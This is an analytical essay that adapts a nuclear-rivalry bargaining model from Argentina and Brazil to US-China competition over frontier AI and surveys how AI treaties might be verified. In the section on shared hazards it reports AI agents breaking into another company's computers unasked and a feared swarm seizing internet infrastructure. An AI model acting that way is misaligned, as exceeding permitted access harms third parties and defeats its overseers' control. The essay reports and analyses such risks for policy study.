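In the late 1980s and early 1990s, scholars of international relations argued over whether states care more about absolute gains or about gains relative to other states. Realists thought fear of falling behind often prevented cooperation, while liberals thought states cared mostly about absolute gains and could cooperate more easily.

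The model contains both motives. V is an absolute gain, while A and L depend on position. If two equal states both build or both renounce, neither has a lead, so the positional losses cancel out of M.

When both states renounce, the fear of falling behind drops out of the price, but the absolute value V, which covers the other reasons for wanting the weapon, remains. If V were 8 instead of 2, the mutual price would be +2, and each state would lose by renouncing even if its rival did the same. Inspection would not make the agreement hold, because a state caught cheating would end up in a race that it preferred to joint restraint. Two equal states both gain from renouncing together only if V is smaller than K + S + W, which is 6 here.

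Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that a concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two rivals, but finds that it matters much less if their game is not already a prisoner's dilemma in absolute gains. To illustrate this with a variation on our model, suppose each state's satisfaction also rises by k for every unit by which its payoff exceeds its rival's, and falls by k for every unit by which it trails, with k set at one half. On the security-dilemma numbers, a lone builder leads by 11, so the temptation more than doubles to 10.5, and the required chance of detection rises from 56 to 72 per cent. On the low-fear numbers, the lead is only 1, so the temptation rises from 0 to 0.5, and inspectors need to catch one cheat in nine. With these low-fear payoffs, a state would match its neighbour's bomb only if it cared more than three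 times as much about the gap as about its own payoff. The mutual price stays at −4 throughout, because there is no gap between two states with equal payoffs.

Snidal also finds that the effect weakens further with more than two competitors. Argentina had quarrels with Chile and Britain as well as Brazil, so a two-state model probably exaggerates how much it cared about its lead over Brazil.

A large L, though, reflects a country's circumstances rather than its character. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) attributes a state's concern for relative gains to the constraints it faces, so that concern can change while the state's preferences stay the same. The dam settlement of 1979 may have had this effect, by making a Brazilian bomb less frightening to Buenos Aires without changing what anyone there wanted. Open University's *China and the USA* likewise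 notes that relative gains matter more against a powerful, hostile rival than against a state that seems less of a threat. An L of 6 therefore describes the fear, but a historian would still have to explain where it came from.

A blog post for students, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), argues that anything worth fighting over can be divided, so one side's better deal is always the other's worse deal. It treats the 1993 border agreement between China and India as a relative loss for India, which accepted less than it wanted, regardless of any goodwill that followed. That argument fits border disputes better than nuclear weapons. In the security-dilemma model, two states that both build have a combined payoff of −8, while two that both renounce have 0, because the money and effort they save do not come out of either state's share.

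The realist Joseph Grieco raised a more troublesome criticism in an exchange published as *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). He objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of answering it, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons states care about relative gains. The present model is open to the same kind of objection because it assumes that two bombs cancel out exactly, and they may not if one rival is stronger.

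### When one rival is stronger

Between 1978 and 1983, Argentina nearly went to war with Chile and lost a war to Britain, its economy shrank, and its military government collapsed. Brazil also had severe economic troubles but kept or improved its position in South America. Spektor summarises a version of the security-dilemma reading in which a weakened Argentina sought nuclear agreements to constrain a stronger neighbour that might otherwise proceed with its nuclear programme without any commitments to Argentina.

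To add inequality to the model, suppose that if both states build, the stronger gains an edge worth g and the weaker loses g. The other security-dilemma numbers stay the same.

| Edge, g | Mutual price for the stronger state | Mutual price for the weaker state | One-sided price for the weaker state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| 1 | −3 | −5 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −7 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | −9 | −3 |

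With an edge of 1, the bargain still benefits both states, but the stronger one has less to lose from being caught. Inspectors must catch it at least five times in eight, compared with half the time for the weaker state, so a shared inspectorate must meet the higher standard.

With an edge of 3, both states would still gain by renouncing together, but the weaker state would no longer match its rival's bomb, because losing a race would be worse than staying out of one. Its threat to retaliate is therefore not credible, and only outsiders can restrain the stronger state. This assumes L stays at 6. L might well be higher when the stronger neighbour has the bomb, which would make the threat credible again. With an edge of 5, the stronger state prefers a race to joint renunciation and would need compensation to accept it, perhaps in trade.

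The weaker state gains more from a joint renunciation, so it should be keener to agree one. The history fits this pattern in one respect. In the early 1980s Argentina tried to negotiate a joint statement renouncing peaceful nuclear explosions, and Brazil turned down its overtures for the next ten years. But Argentina made its first overtures when its decline was only beginning and its nuclear programme was still ahead of Brazil's, so decline explains its persistence better than its first move.

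Decline also does not seem to have made Argentina afraid. If it had, Argentine officers should have worried more about Brazil as the gap widened, but by 1984 Argentina's military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy in a regional war. Brazil's armed services made agreement slower, and Argentine interviewees told Spektor that they could wait because they had little fear of Brazil's nuclear intentions.

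If the gap between the states changes, a bargain that suits both when they sign it may not suit the stronger one later. Suppose one state's edge grows from 0 to 5 over a decade. Its mutual price rises from −4 to +1, and it would then want to leave. A weaker state that foresaw this might doubt the promise from the start, or even build first while it still could. *War as a Commitment Problem* finds the same problem behind several kinds of conflict, including preventive war, and traces it to large and rapid shifts in power.

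Leaving the NPT would have been more awkward for Brazil than leaving the Guadalajara Agreement. If this adds 2 to the outside penalties, the stronger state's mutual price falls from +1 to −1, and that state stays in the treaty. Later treaties that looked less reciprocal may have protected Argentina better than the Guadalajara Agreement did. No evidence suggests that Argentina joined the NPT for this reason, and its interest in foreign markets is enough to explain why it joined.

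### What the model leaves out

Argentina and Brazil were never in the bottom right-hand cell of the payoff table, where both states build. They began as hedgers and gave up less than the model's states do. A richer model would include intermediate positions like hedging. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018), for example, two states choose how much to arm as well as whether to attack.

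The low-fear numbers also make it hard to explain why neither state renounced in 1980, since they imply that each would have done so alone. The values may have been different then. Suppose V was 5, because officers and planners still had high hopes for the technology, and S was 0, because European suppliers had not yet joined the American restrictions. The mutual price would have been +1 even with L as low as 1, and neither state would have renounced on any terms. On this account, fear of the neighbour was low all along, and the bargain became possible in 1990 because V had fallen and S had risen.

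Officials in the same government can also assign different values in the model. A Brazilian air force officer might have put V at 7 and a finance minister at 0, and the decision depended on which of them the president listened to. Treaties can benefit a leader in ways the payoff table does not include. Some scholars argue that Argentina's President Alfonsín wanted international commitments partly because they would help him assert authority over the armed forces.

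Acting together may also have had a value unrelated to fear. Spektor finds that Brazilian officials came to see a common front with Argentina as a shield against pressure to join the NPT. If a joint arrangement was worth even 1 unit more to each state than renouncing alone, each would have had a reason to wait for the other, however little it feared a neighbouring bomb. On the low-fear reading, neither state needed reciprocity as protection against its rival, but both may still have wanted it as a way to get better terms from everyone else.

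The model also leaves out time. Suppose the two states face the same choice every year, cheating always comes to light after a year, and both build from then on. If a state values next year's payoff at a fraction d of this year's, it complies when (1 − d)T + dM ≤ 0. This is the inspection formula with d in place of the chance of detection, so on the security-dilemma numbers d must be at least 5/9. A state that discounts each year by 10 per cent would be deterred even if its cheating took five years to come to light, but not if it took six. Repetition can therefore make up for slow inspectors, but only if the injured state can still respond. As *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* observes, a game in which one side can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because there may be no second round.

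Finally, governments can revise their view of a rival. An Argentine official in 1985 would not have known whether Brazil would turn out to be hostile. A Brazilian bomb would mean a loss of 6 if it did and a loss of 1 if it did not. Weighting these losses by their likelihood, he would have wanted to match a Brazilian bomb only if he put the chance of a hostile Brazil above 60 per cent. Each presidential visit to a formerly secret plant gave him a chance to revise that estimate. If it started above 60 per cent and later fell below it, Argentina's restraint would have depended on Brazil's at first but not later. The treaties changed in the same direction between 1991 and 1998.

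## How the stakes differ in a rivalry over advanced AI

In 1990 a nuclear weapon would have been of little use to Argentina or Brazil apart from its effect on the other country. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) would be very valuable to the United States and China even if neither cared what the other had. Companies sell it, programmers and scientists work with it, and armed forces want it. The model in which two states each build or renounce can also describe this rivalry, but most of its terms need new values.

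| Term | Argentina and Brazil | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| V, value whatever the rival does | 2 | 8 |
| K, cost of building | 3 | 3 |
| S, penalties from outsiders | 2 | 0 |
| W, extra cost of a race | 1 | 1 |
| A, gain from being the only one to build | 8 | 10 |
| L, loss from being the only one without | 6 | 12 |

The South American column uses the security-dilemma numbers. The AI column is a rough guess based on evidence from 2025 and 2026, because nobody has measured any of these quantities.

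### Products and weapons from the same machines

AI companies have paying customers, whereas nobody was going to pay Argentina for a bomb. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that annualised revenue at Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had passed $65 billion. In November the company raised $81 billion in its initial public offering, the largest on record according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

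Advanced AI is also expensive to develop. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, projected that a frontier training run in 2030 might need cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for that year, although this money also pays for running existing services. High costs helped to make restraint attractive in South America, but in AI, investors supply the money because they expect more back. The table therefore leaves K at 3 and accounts for the difference in V.

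The 1991 treaties could ban only the making of nuclear explosives, so each state gave up just the benefits of a bomb. AI has no equally clear point at which a civil project becomes a military one. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A state that gave up the most capable systems because of their military uses would also give up the revenue and medical research they make possible.

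Governments can still restrict particular uses of AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is the nearest AI equivalent so far to the Argentine-Brazilian bargain, because it forbids one use without restricting the technology itself. The two countries also give up about as little as Argentina and Brazil did. Bessent said that competition between the United States and China would not affect the agreement.

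### Whether a lead would last

A state with the only bomb in South America would have had an advantage until its neighbour built one. Some people expect a lead in AI to last much longer, because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. If each generation speeds up the next, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival could close it.

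There is some evidence of such acceleration. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly for this reason. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the change to help from AI.

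But the gaps between competitors are still small. Amodei says the leading American companies are usually no more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models lag by six to seven months, and would lag by thirteen to fourteen without the benefit of following the Americans closely. Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods and read published research. These small gaps are hard to reconcile with a lead that grows by itself, though self-improvement may be too recent to have widened them.

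A bargain depends more on what the two governments believe than on who turns out to be right. In September Trump said, "Whoever wins AI wins", as quoted by the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against cyberattacks that use "dangerous" Chinese models. Daley finds that even a modest agreement, in which each side warns the other of large training runs, would not appeal to the side in the lead if it expected a lasting advantage, because a warning would help the side that is behind. If both states see the race this way, A and L are large.

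### Private developers

State bodies ran the Argentine and Brazilian programmes, so two presidents could commit almost everyone who mattered. Private companies develop most frontier AI in the United States, and each has rivals at home as well as in China. Belfield expected regulators to be able to concentrate on the five to ten largest companies, but even five is a large number for a bargain. If a company has four rivals, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all four will is only about two in three.

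Companies can be frank about the possible disadvantages of holding back. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. This commercial risk reflects the same concern for position that the model assigns to states.

A government can make its own companies move together, which no single company can do. A federal law could therefore act as the outside penalty S between Anthropic and its American rival OpenAI, but it would not bind a developer in China.

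### Suppliers who are also rivals

S is 0 because no third country can press the United States and China the way lenders and nuclear suppliers pressed Argentina and Brazil. The two powers do punish each other. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and China could obviously retaliate by restricting its exports of critical minerals such as gallium and germanium. But each country imposes such penalties because the other is a rival, and they would count towards S only if a state could avoid them by renouncing frontier AI.

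Belfield proposes that only countries with a certified system of AI regulation be allowed to import the most advanced chips. This would give suppliers strong leverage because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each sensitive good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls.

However, the United States and its allies hold most of this leverage, so nobody could easily use it on the United States. The leverage may also be weakening. The H200 is the best chip that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, may sell to China under licence. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own supply, though he added that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. Amodei wants the United States to pursue safety talks with China while keeping its export controls, which would rule out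 relaxing them, the most obvious concession it could offer.

### Twelve years or a few months

Argentina and Brazil took twelve years to get from the dam settlement of 1979 to the treaties of 1991. They had that much time because their nuclear programmes moved slowly.

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. China's lag of six or seven months behind the United States would fit about 22 times into the twelve years of rapprochement between Argentina and Brazil. The Guadalajara Agreement requires six months' notice of withdrawal, which is a short time in a nuclear programme but about as long as China's entire lag in AI.

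Diplomacy has also become quicker. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and they agreed on military decisions less than two months after an AI dialogue was announced. But that agreement was easy to reach, and a limit on training would need far more preparation.

### Why inspection alone would fail

With the AI values, each state would lose 8 − 3 − 0 − 1 = 4 by renouncing together with its rival, whereas Argentina and Brazil each gained 4. A state that renounced alone would lose 4 + 12 = 16, and the temptation to build while the rival holds back is 8 + 10 − 3 − 0 = 15.

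Because a race is worth 4 to each state, even certain detection would not deter cheating.

Suppose instead that each state receives an inducement worth 6 while it complies, such as access to chips, minerals or markets, and loses it by cheating. With p again as the chance of detection, a state complies when:

**(1 − p) × 15 + p × 4 ≤ 6**

This requires p to be at least 9/11, or about 82 per cent. If a cheat could keep collecting the inducement until it was caught, p would have to be at least 15/17, or about 88 per cent. An inducement worth less than 4 would not deter cheating even if inspectors caught every cheat.

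Changing beliefs about first-mover advantage would help, but not enough to secure a bargain by itself. If both governments decided that a lead would soon disappear, so that A and L were only 3, the loss from holding back alone would drop to 7 and the temptation to cheat to 8. Each state would still lose 4 if both held back, so neither would want the bargain without an inducement. With an inducement worth 6, however, inspectors would need to catch only half of all cheats.

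A narrower ban could have the same effect as an inducement. If the ban preserved 6 of the 8 units that AI is worth and still spared each state the same costs, the mutual price would be −2 and the required chance of detection would again be 9/11. In practice it would spare them less, since companies would keep building data centres for permitted work. Still, the narrowness of the South American treaties seems to be their most useful feature here. A ban on letting AI systems develop their successors without human control, for example, would leave most of today's products on sale.

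The American lead makes agreement even harder. If a race gave the United States an edge worth 3 at China's expense, the United States would need an inducement worth 7 to agree to mutual restraint, and China would need one worth 1. But China has less to offer.

### A hazard to both sides

An AI system that escapes its developer's control could do damage anywhere, including in the country that built it, whereas a Brazilian bomb would have posed little danger to Brazil as long as nobody used it. The argument so far leaves out this risk because it assumes that AI harms only the state that lacks it.

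During a test in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei accepts that the damage was minimal, but worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic.

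To put this in the model, suppose that if either state builds, a shared hazard lowers each state's payoff by 10. That could represent a one-in-ten chance of losing 100. A race is now worth 4 − 10 = −6, and building alone is worth 15 − 10 = 5. Renouncing together becomes attractive without any inducement. The required chance of detection is 5 / (5 + 6), or 5/11, which is lower than the 5/9 for Argentina and Brazil on the security-dilemma reading.

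The shared hazard is a strong reason to renounce together, but not a reason to renounce alone. If China builds anyway, the United States faces the hazard whether or not it builds too, so renouncing alone still leaves it 16 worse off.

That last result depends on the assumption that one builder is as dangerous as two. If each builder instead adds 5 to the hazard, a rival that holds back alone still removes half the danger.

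| Case | Mutual price | One-sided price | Temptation | Required chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hazard or inducement | 4 | 16 | 15 | None is enough |
| Inducement worth 6 if both comply | −2 | 16 | 9 | 9/11 |
| Hazard of 10 from any builder | −6 | 16 | 5 | 5/11 |
| Hazard of 5 from each builder | −6 | 11 | 10 | 5/8 |

ChinaTalk's estimate raises another doubt about the figure of 16. If Chinese developers depend on American models to make progress, an American slowdown also slows China. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could therefore hold its models back or restrict companies' compute, the processing power they use to train and run AI, without losing its lead, and so could regulate without an agreement. To exaggerate the effect, suppose that China would have only an even chance of building frontier AI if the United States stopped. With the hazard of 10 from any builder,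 renouncing alone would then leave the United States 5 worse off instead of 16. It would leave the United States better off only if China's chance fell below about 27 per cent. ChinaTalk does not claim that the effect is this large, and it discusses slowing down, which uses up a lead much more gradually than stopping.

The main disagreement is over the size of the hazard. Two equal states both gain from renouncing only if it exceeds 4. Amodei thinks it may be far smaller for a careful developer, since he believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Governments may also disagree. If Washington put the hazard at 10 and Beijing put it at 2, Beijing would expect to lose 2 by renouncing and would want compensation.

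Faster progress also makes cheating safer. If a cheat gains a head start worth 3 before inspectors notice, the required chance of detection rises from 5/11 to 5/8 in the case of a hazard from any builder. If progress were twice as fast, the head start would be worth 6, and inspectors would have to be certain of catching the cheat.

The leading developers are proposing to slow down, which is a much smaller step than renouncing. Suppose that, before counting the hazard, each side loses a tenth as much by slowing down as it would by renouncing. If both slowed down, each would lose 0.4, which would be worthwhile if the extra time reduced the hazard of 10 by more than 0.4. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A side that slowed down alone would lose 1.6 and be no safer if its rival's systems remained as dangerous as before.

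### What the companies have offered

AI companies have publicly distinguished between restraint together and restraint alone. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how capable its models become. The company dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes sense if a company fears that rivals would overtake it while it paused alone, because a company with a long lead can pause without falling behind.

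A later Anthropic pledge applied only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept". The criticism is fair whenever at least one competitor is sure to refuse, because the pledge then never takes effect. Brazil had for decades used third parties' refusal to avoid being bound by the Treaty of Tlatelolco, but neither Brazil nor Argentina could do this under the Guadalajara Agreement.

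On 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers signed a request called "Pacing the Frontier", according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. They asked the US government to support work on tools that would help humanity deliberately pace automated AI development. Amodo has a commercial interest in the idea because it makes such tools. The signatories want the means to make restraint conditional on a rival's conduct in future, which requires being able to observe that conduct.

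Amodei's September essay proposes three steps, each of which needs more participants than the last. In the first, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, whatever its competitors did. The second, common limits on the rate of progress, would need cooperation from other companies in democratic countries, with government support. The third would need China's cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

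On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improved security and alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend. Smaller-scale research continues. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from expanding its models' capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become.

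Anthropic has therefore accepted some restraint alone, even though the loss of 16 for one-sided restraint would seem to rule that out. The most likely explanation is that six weeks is too short for Anthropic to lose much. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares closed almost 16 per cent higher that day, although Tech Trenches notes that a change to stock indexes also forced some funds to buy. It adds that no outsider saw the original timetable or can check when the pause ends.

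Another of Anthropic's measures gives a rough idea of how much more restraint a company will accept if its rivals must follow the same rule. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. It wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long, though that rule would not cover China.

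None of this is support for stopping. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and developers can make it safe. Thezvi asks whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Such a pause would answer the first reason, which concerns L, but not the other two, which concern V and the size of the hazard. If Amodei still said no, he would be saying that the mutual price is positive.

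### What the governments have agreed

In September Trump rejected a slowdown, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Chinese reactions to Amodei's essay were also hostile. Alberto quotes one that dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook" and a Global Times article that described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

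The two governments nevertheless announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that month, after Xi visited Washington. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November Bessent said its purpose was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other.

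At Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Both presidents have accepted, at least in words, that AI is a shared hazard. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough in the talks, and the dispute over chips continued.

The incident channel resembles the advance notice that Argentina and Brazil gave each other of their enrichment announcements, which also required little of either government and came before any ban. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither has publicly offered to slow his country's AI development if the other does the same.

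## Whether AI rivals could inspect each other as Argentina and Brazil do

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would need a way to check whether the other was complying. ABACC's inspectors can check Argentina and Brazil because they can weigh the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that a developer produces by running data through a program on thousands of chips. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, so a person could carry a copy out of the building on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors would find nothing missing, because the original file would still be there.

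### What could take the place of uranium

Researchers who study how to check AI agreements mostly propose counting chips, which few companies can make and every developer needs. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI equivalents. The closest equivalent to a list of nuclear material is a confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre. The paper rates its feasibility as low for now, because no central body has the power to demand one. That obstacle is political, since two governments could create such a body by treaty, as Argentina and Brazil did.

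However, an inspector learns less from a chip than from a sample of uranium. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent has few uses, but a chip can train a forbidden model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Inspectors would have to count the chips and also find out how they had been used.

### Counting the chips

The simplest method needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, describe roughly these steps:

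1. Each government lists its data centres that house AI chips, and the number of chips in each.
2. Inspectors visit and check a random sample of chips against the list.
3. Cameras and guarded perimeters make it hard to remove chips between visits.
4. Inspectors at the chip factories record each new chip and follow it to a data centre.

Sampling makes the second step manageable. If 1 per cent of the chips in a large data centre were missing, an inspector who checked 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of noticing.

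The fourth step is feasible because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, by Scher and Thiergart's count. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, but about a million would still be unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

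Chips could also help verify their own location. Servers in known places would send a chip a signal, and the delay before its reply would show the farthest away it could be. Each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, so a state that extracted the key could make another machine reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart think chips secure enough to prevent this are at least two years away.

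### Checking a training run without seeing the model

Suppose both states ban training runs that use more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer must show that its runs were smaller without handing over its weights, data or code. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report that Oxford University's AI governance initiative published in July 2025, outline a way to do this. Applied to a training run, it would work roughly as follows:

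1. The developer saves its code, its data and regular snapshots of the weights, and computes a "hash" of each file. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
2. The rival receives the hashes straight away, so the developer can't change its story later.
3. The rival picks a few stretches of the run at random.
4. The developer takes the files for those stretches to a neutral data centre that both states built and guard. Computers there confirm that the files match the hashes, then repeat the calculation.
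5. Only the verdict leaves the neutral data centre.

This shows that the declared work was genuine. Inspectors must then show that it took up all the chips' time, much as they would balance a uranium ledger. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If the checked records account for 97 per cent of them, 2.6 million are unaccounted for. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second per chip, a rough figure for Nvidia's H100, the operator could use those hours to hide a run of nearly 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Koopmanschap and Barten list four treaty proposals that would ban runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The hidden run would be almost four times the strictest limit but less than half a per cent of the loosest.

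*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that would produce the hashes. It would sit on the cables between a data centre's chips and the outside world and hash everything that passed. If a developer had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The developer could watch the line to the rival and confirm that it carried only hashes. Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to take a small team a few months. The device would not stop a secret calculation inside the data centre, but it should make sending the result out by cable very hard.

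A cheat could hide information in the differences that the method must permit, because AI chips do not always produce exactly the same numbers when they repeat a calculation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open problem how to spot code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. The neutral data centre also does not exist, and both states would have to believe that nobody had sabotaged its chips. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

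Inspectors could avoid most of this with a cruder approach, limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips so that each group could answer customers' questions but not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to code. Where no check gives enough assurance, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the owner switch the chips off while inspectors confirm that they stay off. That would be reliable, but both countries would lose the ordinary products that make AI so valuable to them.

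### Finding data centres that nobody declared

None of these methods helps with a site that inspectors don't know about, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider the weakest point of any agreement. They find that satellites can usually spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100 chips, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

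The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure is for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if it tried.

Whether that matters depends on the limit. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 hidden chips would take about a month to perform 10²⁵ calculations and eight years to perform 10²⁷. Even 100,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁷. A looser limit is therefore much easier to police, but it would not stay adequate for long because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability.

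### How soon the methods could be ready

Harack and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make verification hard. They assumed that developers could spread training across many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms might improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that treaties might have to cover that work too. After reviewing the literature and consulting across disciplines, they concluded that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They expected checks on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then.

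Scher and Thiergart also assumed a determined opponent, a state willing to spend billions on cheating. They assessed 37 mechanisms and found that the vast majority need years of research. They expected a registry of chips to take less than a year. A tamper-proof processor that reports a chip's location would take one or two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips.

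Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and proposed six largely independent ways to catch violations. Three rely on devices in or around the chips. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and spying. These could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its accomplices carefully.

These are estimates, and nobody has tested most of the methods against a state trying to defeat them. All three reports also assume that governments want verification to succeed. Even the shorter lead times are long compared with China's lag of six or seven months.

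### Who inspects under other treaties

In April 2026 about 60 arms-control specialists and students met online for two days to analyse a database of past agreements from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues looked at 99 inspection arrangements in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 arrangements. In treaties with more than two states, they did so in 53 per cent of arrangements, and international bodies did the rest. Those bodies also carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, which follow a suspicion of cheating.

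Judging by the 58 arrangements, the United States and China would probably inspect each other. But many of the two-party treaties were between Washington and Moscow, so the evidence largely reflects how one pair of rivals behaved. ABACC combines mutual and international inspection, since Argentina and Brazil inspect each other and the IAEA checks the results.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues used the same database to score how demanding each treaty's inspections were, from 0 to 100. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored 59 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19, although a biological attack could kill a vast number of people. The team concludes that political conditions explain such gaps better than the danger of the weapon does. Most of the highest scores went to treaties in which both sides had equal reason and ability to demand rigorous checks.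 The team chose the weights behind the scores, so small differences mean little.

The record of nuclear inspections gives some grounds for optimism. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) reviews the inspection systems for non-proliferation, for American and Russian arsenals, and for nuclear tests. The strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure, though few states are known to have attempted serious cheating. Earlier, weaker systems missed secret nuclear plants.

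Baker considers non-proliferation inspections strongest when they include the Additional Protocol, which Argentina and Brazil refuse. Their uneventful record therefore comes from one of the weaker systems, and it is little evidence of how that system would cope with a state that badly wanted to cheat.

### ABACC and an AI inspectorate compared

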